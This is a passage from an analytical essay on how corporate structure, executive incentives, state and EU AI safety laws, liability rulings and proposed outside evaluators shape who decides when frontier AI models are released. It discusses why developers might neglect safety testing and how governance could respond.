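*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure, rewarding those parts draws people's limited attention away from the others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may produce more but take worse care of the machines.

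Launches are easy to count and sales are reported every quarter, but nobody can count the accidents that a safety test prevented. Executives with a bonus for launches will therefore tend to put too little time into tests, even if they never decide that safety is unimportant. At Boeing, safety made up only about 4% of the annual incentive award. An executive with a bonus for launches may also break a promise that was worth keeping, because the gain shows up in this year's revenue, while the loss of trust builds up over years and isn't recorded in any account.

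Paying people for good safety scores is a risky solution. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a state test in order to improve her own rating. AI developers paid for good scores could similarly train a model to pass the safety tests without making it much safer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two better options. An employer can pay a fixed salary to someone whose job mixes measurable and unmeasurable tasks, so that neither crowds out the other. Or it can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone with weaker ones. The argument for splitting the job supports the Columbia board's proposal for a technical authority with no responsibility for the schedule, and suggests that making Hassabis responsible for both Gemini's schedule and its safety was bad job design.

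But their theory assumes that dividing up the work doesn't change what the boss knows. In an AI lab it easily could, because testers who no longer work beside the developers may miss things, as Google's transferred staff feared.

### When the parent is the cautious one

The parent may also be the one that wants to delay a launch when the unit wants to go ahead. A large company has an established reputation, other products to protect and far more money to lose than a small lab.

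Google made this argument soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, and employees asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing its lead. According to Gizmodo, Pichai and Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could damage users' trust in Google's other products, a danger that small start-ups did not face. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* quotes Dean as saying that Google was "moving more conservatively than a small startup". Billions of people rely on Google's search results, so Google has more trust to lose than a lab whose only product is a chatbot.

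In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a parent company keeps control of decisions about the firm's image partly because a division's managers may prefer a project that is good for the division but bad for the rest of the firm. If a chatbot team wants to launch and the parent company is worried about its reputation, its power to overrule the team is a safety measure.

The amount shareholders can lose also matters, because limited liability protects a small lab's shareholders much as it protected the chemical plants' parents. For example, launching six weeks early might earn $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, which a court would make the developer pay for. Shareholders of an independent lab worth $100 billion can lose no more than that $100 billion, so their expected loss is $1 billion and the early launch is profitable. A parent worth $3 trillion could lose the full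 $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion and it does better by waiting.

A rich parent company can also afford a delay. If the delay cost $2 billion, a company that earns $100 billion a year would lose only 2% of its annual profit. An independent lab with $3 billion in the bank would lose two-thirds of its cash and have to look for investors while its newest model was not yet on the market. In the veto calculation, a lab that might not survive the year has a very low d, so it has little reason to protect a reputation for caution that will help it only in five years.

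This is a good argument, and it makes the story of a careful lab held back by a greedy parent company seem too simple. The evidence that large parent companies behave this way is weaker than the argument.

Google's executives were explaining to worried staff why a start-up had overtaken them, so they had a reason to describe slowness as caution. Some of what Google was holding back may also not have been very good. Fortune (2023) reported that the novelist Robin Sloan tested an AI writing assistant built by Google's researchers and soon found it of little use. Google's caution also didn't last long. Its reputation was just as valuable in early 2023, when it was hurrying to answer ChatGPT, as it had been a few months earlier, but waiting had become riskier because Google now feared for its search business. The veto calculation predicts that a parent will become less patient in that situation.

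A parent company may also be unwilling to accept a delay it can afford. Google could easily pay for Gemini 3.5 Pro's delays in 2026, but Brin still told the lab to move faster. Those delays were not about safety, and Google might be more patient with one that was. By contrast, OpenAI, which depends on selling its models, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. Even Dean, who had defended Google's caution in 2022, expected more freedom from financial pressure once he left.

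A company's concern for its reputation protects people best against harms they can see and trace. Newspapers can publish a screenshot of a chatbot's insult the same day, but if a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen, investigators may never find out which model helped, or whether any did. A parent that is very careful about offensive answers could still be careless about rarer and much worse dangers. The executives who decide also bear only part of the company's loss. If shareholders lost $500 billion in a disaster, the chief executive would lose a job and some shares.

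A cautious parent doesn't need its lab to give up a veto. The parent can already stop any launch, and the lab's veto would add a second way to stop one. If the parent is more careful than the lab, the lab will seldom use its veto, so the promise will do little to constrain the parent. Although the argument from reputation and wealth gives a careful lab a reason to want a parent, it is therefore a poor reason for the parent to refuse the lab a veto.

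Two vetoes would catch dangerous models more often than one, but they would also stop more safe launches. If the parent and the unit each missed one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 25. If each also wrongly stopped one safe launch in ten, together they would stop 19 in every 100. The real benefit would be smaller, because both would read the same testers' report and would often make the same mistake.

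## Which company the safety laws hold responsible

A parent company can't repeal a law the way it can take back a veto it promised to its lab. California's safety law for frontier models has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already covers such models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers. These laws make corporate form less important in deciding who must test a model and publish the results, but it still has a large effect on the size of a fine and on who pays the victims if a model causes a disaster.

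### Who counts as the developer

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller.

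Google therefore can't avoid the extra duties by moving Gemini into a small subsidiary. SpaceX's purchase of xAI didn't change xAI's duties, because Musk already controlled both companies and SpaceX's revenue would have counted from the day the law took effect. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control, a term the law doesn't define. Whether an investor has control matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, since each earns far more than $500 million by itself, but it could matter for a newcomer. Alphabet, for example, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's new company. If Discovery Loop trained a frontier model before it had much revenue, its duties would depend on whether Alphabet controlled it.

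The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and adds that a "person" can be a group of persons acting in concert, which could describe a parent and a subsidiary that train a model together. The revenue test was a late change from an earlier version that defined large developers by computing power and set maximum fines ten times higher, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

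The EU's AI Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider's revenue doesn't affect whether these rules apply.

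The EU and Californian definitions can make different companies in the same group responsible. If a British subsidiary trained a model and its American parent sold it under the parent's brand, the parent would be the EU provider. Under California's law, the subsidiary would be a developer because it trained the model, and the parent probably would be too if it had ordered the training. The parent could argue that it trained nothing, and the subsidiary could argue that it never offered the model to outsiders. A court would probably reject a reading that left nobody responsible, but California's law doesn't address this case directly.

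### The same model under three owners

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and sells it in California, New York and the EU. The developer could be a business unit of a group with $300 billion in annual revenue, a wholly owned subsidiary of that group with $100 million in annual revenue of its own, or an independent lab with the same revenue as the subsidiary.

| | Business unit | Wholly owned subsidiary | Independent lab |
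|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the duties | The parent | The subsidiary, and possibly the parent | The lab |
| Revenue that counts in California and New York | $300 billion | $300 billion | $100 million |
| Must publish and follow a safety framework there | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must publish risk test results there at launch | Yes, in summary | Yes, in summary | No |
| Must report critical safety incidents there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
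| Maximum fine in California | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | None |
| Maximum fine in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same | None |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum EU fine | $9 billion | $9 billion or €15 million | €15 million |

The American fines in the table are for breaking the main safety duties. New York can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement about its ownership.

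In the two states, the independent lab must publish basic information about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined under either law. An identical subsidiary of a rich group would be subject to all of the laws' duties and fines.

The American fines are trivial for the group, though. At $300 billion a year, it earns $1 million in less than two minutes. Suppose its safety framework requires it to hold back the model that helps novices make pathogens, and it launches the model on the 15th anyway. That would violate SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. But the group could instead change the framework on the 14th to allow the launch. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so they could appear nearly a month after the launch.

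These laws can still prevent some lapses like those of 2025. Large developers must now publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they deploy a model, which includes making it available for outsiders to use. In 2025, Google launched a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it had promised. The same launch would now break the law, because a public preview counts as deployment.

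The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the business unit, that is $9 billion, several times the $2 billion cost of the most expensive six-week delay in the earlier example. For the independent lab, 3% would be only $3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, roughly a sixth of its revenue.

The subsidiary's maximum fine is less certain. In competition cases, European courts generally treat a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one "undertaking" and base the maximum fine on the group's turnover. The AI Act's article on fines for general-purpose models refers to the turnover of the "provider". The Commission could argue that this includes the parent's turnover, and the subsidiary could argue that it means only its own $100 million. The group can avoid this dispute by selling the model under the parent's name, but that makes the parent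 the provider, so the larger limit applies.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which neither state law allows. A threat to remove Gemini from the European market would affect Google the same way whether a unit or a subsidiary had built the model.

### Who inside the company has to take responsibility

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its "internal governance practices" but lets it choose them, and it doesn't require a developer to appoint a safety officer. A large developer must also give staff who assess catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers. It must show these reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses.

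The directors who must receive a tester's warning are the parent company's if the AI group is a business unit, and the subsidiary's own if it is a subsidiary. A subsidiary's directors may have little to do with its models. If a group made a company like DeepMind Technologies Limited its official developer, a warning could satisfy the law by reaching two administrative directors, without reaching the parent's board.

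New York requires developers to name three contacts for official inquiries, but the contacts need no authority over releases. Its ownership rule is more useful because it requires a large developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it if the company or its ultimate parent is private, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded. OpenAI is still private, so its list should include Microsoft and the foundation. The state must publish the names of the developers that file, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to publish their owners.

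The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes furthest. Developers can sign this 2025 document as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code gives signatories a standard way to divide responsibility for the gravest risks:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the work. A smaller company can give this job to one director.
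- Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors that work.
- An internal or external auditor checks whether the process is adequate.

The rule about a separate executive resembles the Columbia board's demand for safety staff outside the shuttle programme. At Google, Kavukcuoglu could not hold that job because he runs Gemini's development. Kent Walker, whose division took over the testers in September, apparently could hold it. But the code doesn't give this executive a veto, and the chief executive can dismiss whoever holds the job.

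### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing employees who manage critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who sues over a dismissal only has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

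This protection applies to small developers as well as large ones, but it covers few jobs. A Gemini engineer who isn't responsible for safety risks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The special protection also binds the "frontier developer", but other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's workforce. If a subsidiary were the developer and a sister company dismissed a tester, the sister company could argue that the rule did not bind it. If the lab were a business unit, the developer and the employer would more likely be the same company. American state law may also not protect testers in London at all.

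The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so staff in New York depend on the state's general employment law, which covers dangers to public health. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel, and in the Commission's view, large subsidiaries can't rely only on their parent company's channel. Under the code of practice, signatories should also remind staff of the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against those who take concerns to the authorities.

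### When a parent pays for its subsidiary's harm

If someone uses a model to cause a disaster, any fine will be small compared with the damage. Neither state's law sets up compensation for victims, and New York's law bars private lawsuits over violations of it, so victims would have to bring claims under ordinary law, such as for negligence.

If an AI developer is a business unit, it has no separate assets or debts, so victims can claim against everything the company owns. If the developer is a subsidiary, limited liability means victims can collect only what the subsidiary owns, unless they can also hold the parent responsible.

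In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the ruling behind the emissions study, the US Supreme Court described two ways a parent company can be liable for pollution at a subsidiary's site. The company that became Bestfoods had owned a chemical maker with a badly polluted site in Michigan, and the government wanted it to pay for the cleanup. The court held that owning a subsidiary, and even controlling it in the usual ways, does not make the parent liable. A parent is liable for its subsidiary's debts if it misused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud, and for its own conduct if it managed the polluting operations itself.

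Courts presume that an executive who works for both companies is acting for the subsidiary when running its business. But one of the parent's managers, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a large part in the subsidiary's environmental decisions. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether that made the parent an operator of the plant. The ruling interpreted a cleanup law, so it would not settle a case about AI, but its reasoning drew on general company law. If a parent's executives decided when to release an AI subsidiary's models but held no position there, people harmed by the models could argue that the parent had released them.

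Britain's Supreme Court was more favourable to the victims in *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019). More than 1,800 Zambian villagers had sued Vedanta, a British mining group, over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The court let the case proceed in England because Vedanta had arguably taken on a duty to the villagers itself. Such a duty depended on how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the relevant operations. A parent could even owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiary but failed to do so. The companies settled before a trial, so no court decided whether Vedanta was liable.

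Under both rulings, a parent that publishes a safety framework for the whole group, tests its subsidiary's models and approves each launch would be easier to hold liable than one that stays out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. A parent could therefore reduce its liability by giving an AI subsidiary real control over releases, as DeepMind's founders wanted. But the parent would then have less to lose from a disaster and less reason to pay for safety, unless the law also required the subsidiary to hold enough insurance or capital.

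### Proposals to move the decision outside the company

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia, along with Musk and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safety checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

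The auditor is the only layer of oversight from outside the company, and the accord gives it no power to stop a launch. The committee's strength would depend on the company's corporate form. Google DeepMind has no board, so its committee would have to be formed at Alphabet. Musk can choose every director of SpaceX, so its committee could be independent of other managers but hardly of him.

Anthropic had already proposed stronger rules in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that every frontier developer should have a qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. The government could also block risky models.

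Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace. The evaluators would have employee-like access, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government could block training runs or releases. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the wait, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026).

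Evaluators inside a lab could have the access that Google's transferred testers feared losing, along with some independence from the managers who want to launch. Google could not move them to global affairs, but it could still leave them out of meetings. The law would therefore need to specify what they can see, and somebody other than the lab should decide whether they keep their jobs.

The power to block a release would change the pathogen example most. A regulator could order the six-week delay whether or not Pichai, Musk or OpenAI's board wanted to launch, much as the FAA can stop a SpaceX launch. But the regulator would have to work quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different proposal, in which a US government centre would evaluate every frontier model before release but couldn't block any. Developers could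 also launch if the centre missed its deadline, so if it were understaffed, models could be released before it had finished evaluating them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. The objection is fair for audits and resident evaluators. If they cost $20 million a year, they would take a fifth of the $100 million lab's revenue and almost none of the $300 billion group's. Requiring them could push small labs to sell themselves to large companies. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most of the businesses Sacks has in mind, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone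 can download and modify.

The charge fits the waiting period less well, because waiting most burdens a lab that releases powerful models often, as Anthropic does. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently put off training its next model for six weeks. But if every lab has to wait equally long, the rule could preserve the current order, with Anthropic near the top. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, about Amodei's first essay in September, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, and Amodei does ask for a law in his November plan.

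Congress had passed none of this by early December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, could push a bill through but may meet resistance from the White House. A federal law could also weaken the existing rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Anthropic's June proposal would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.
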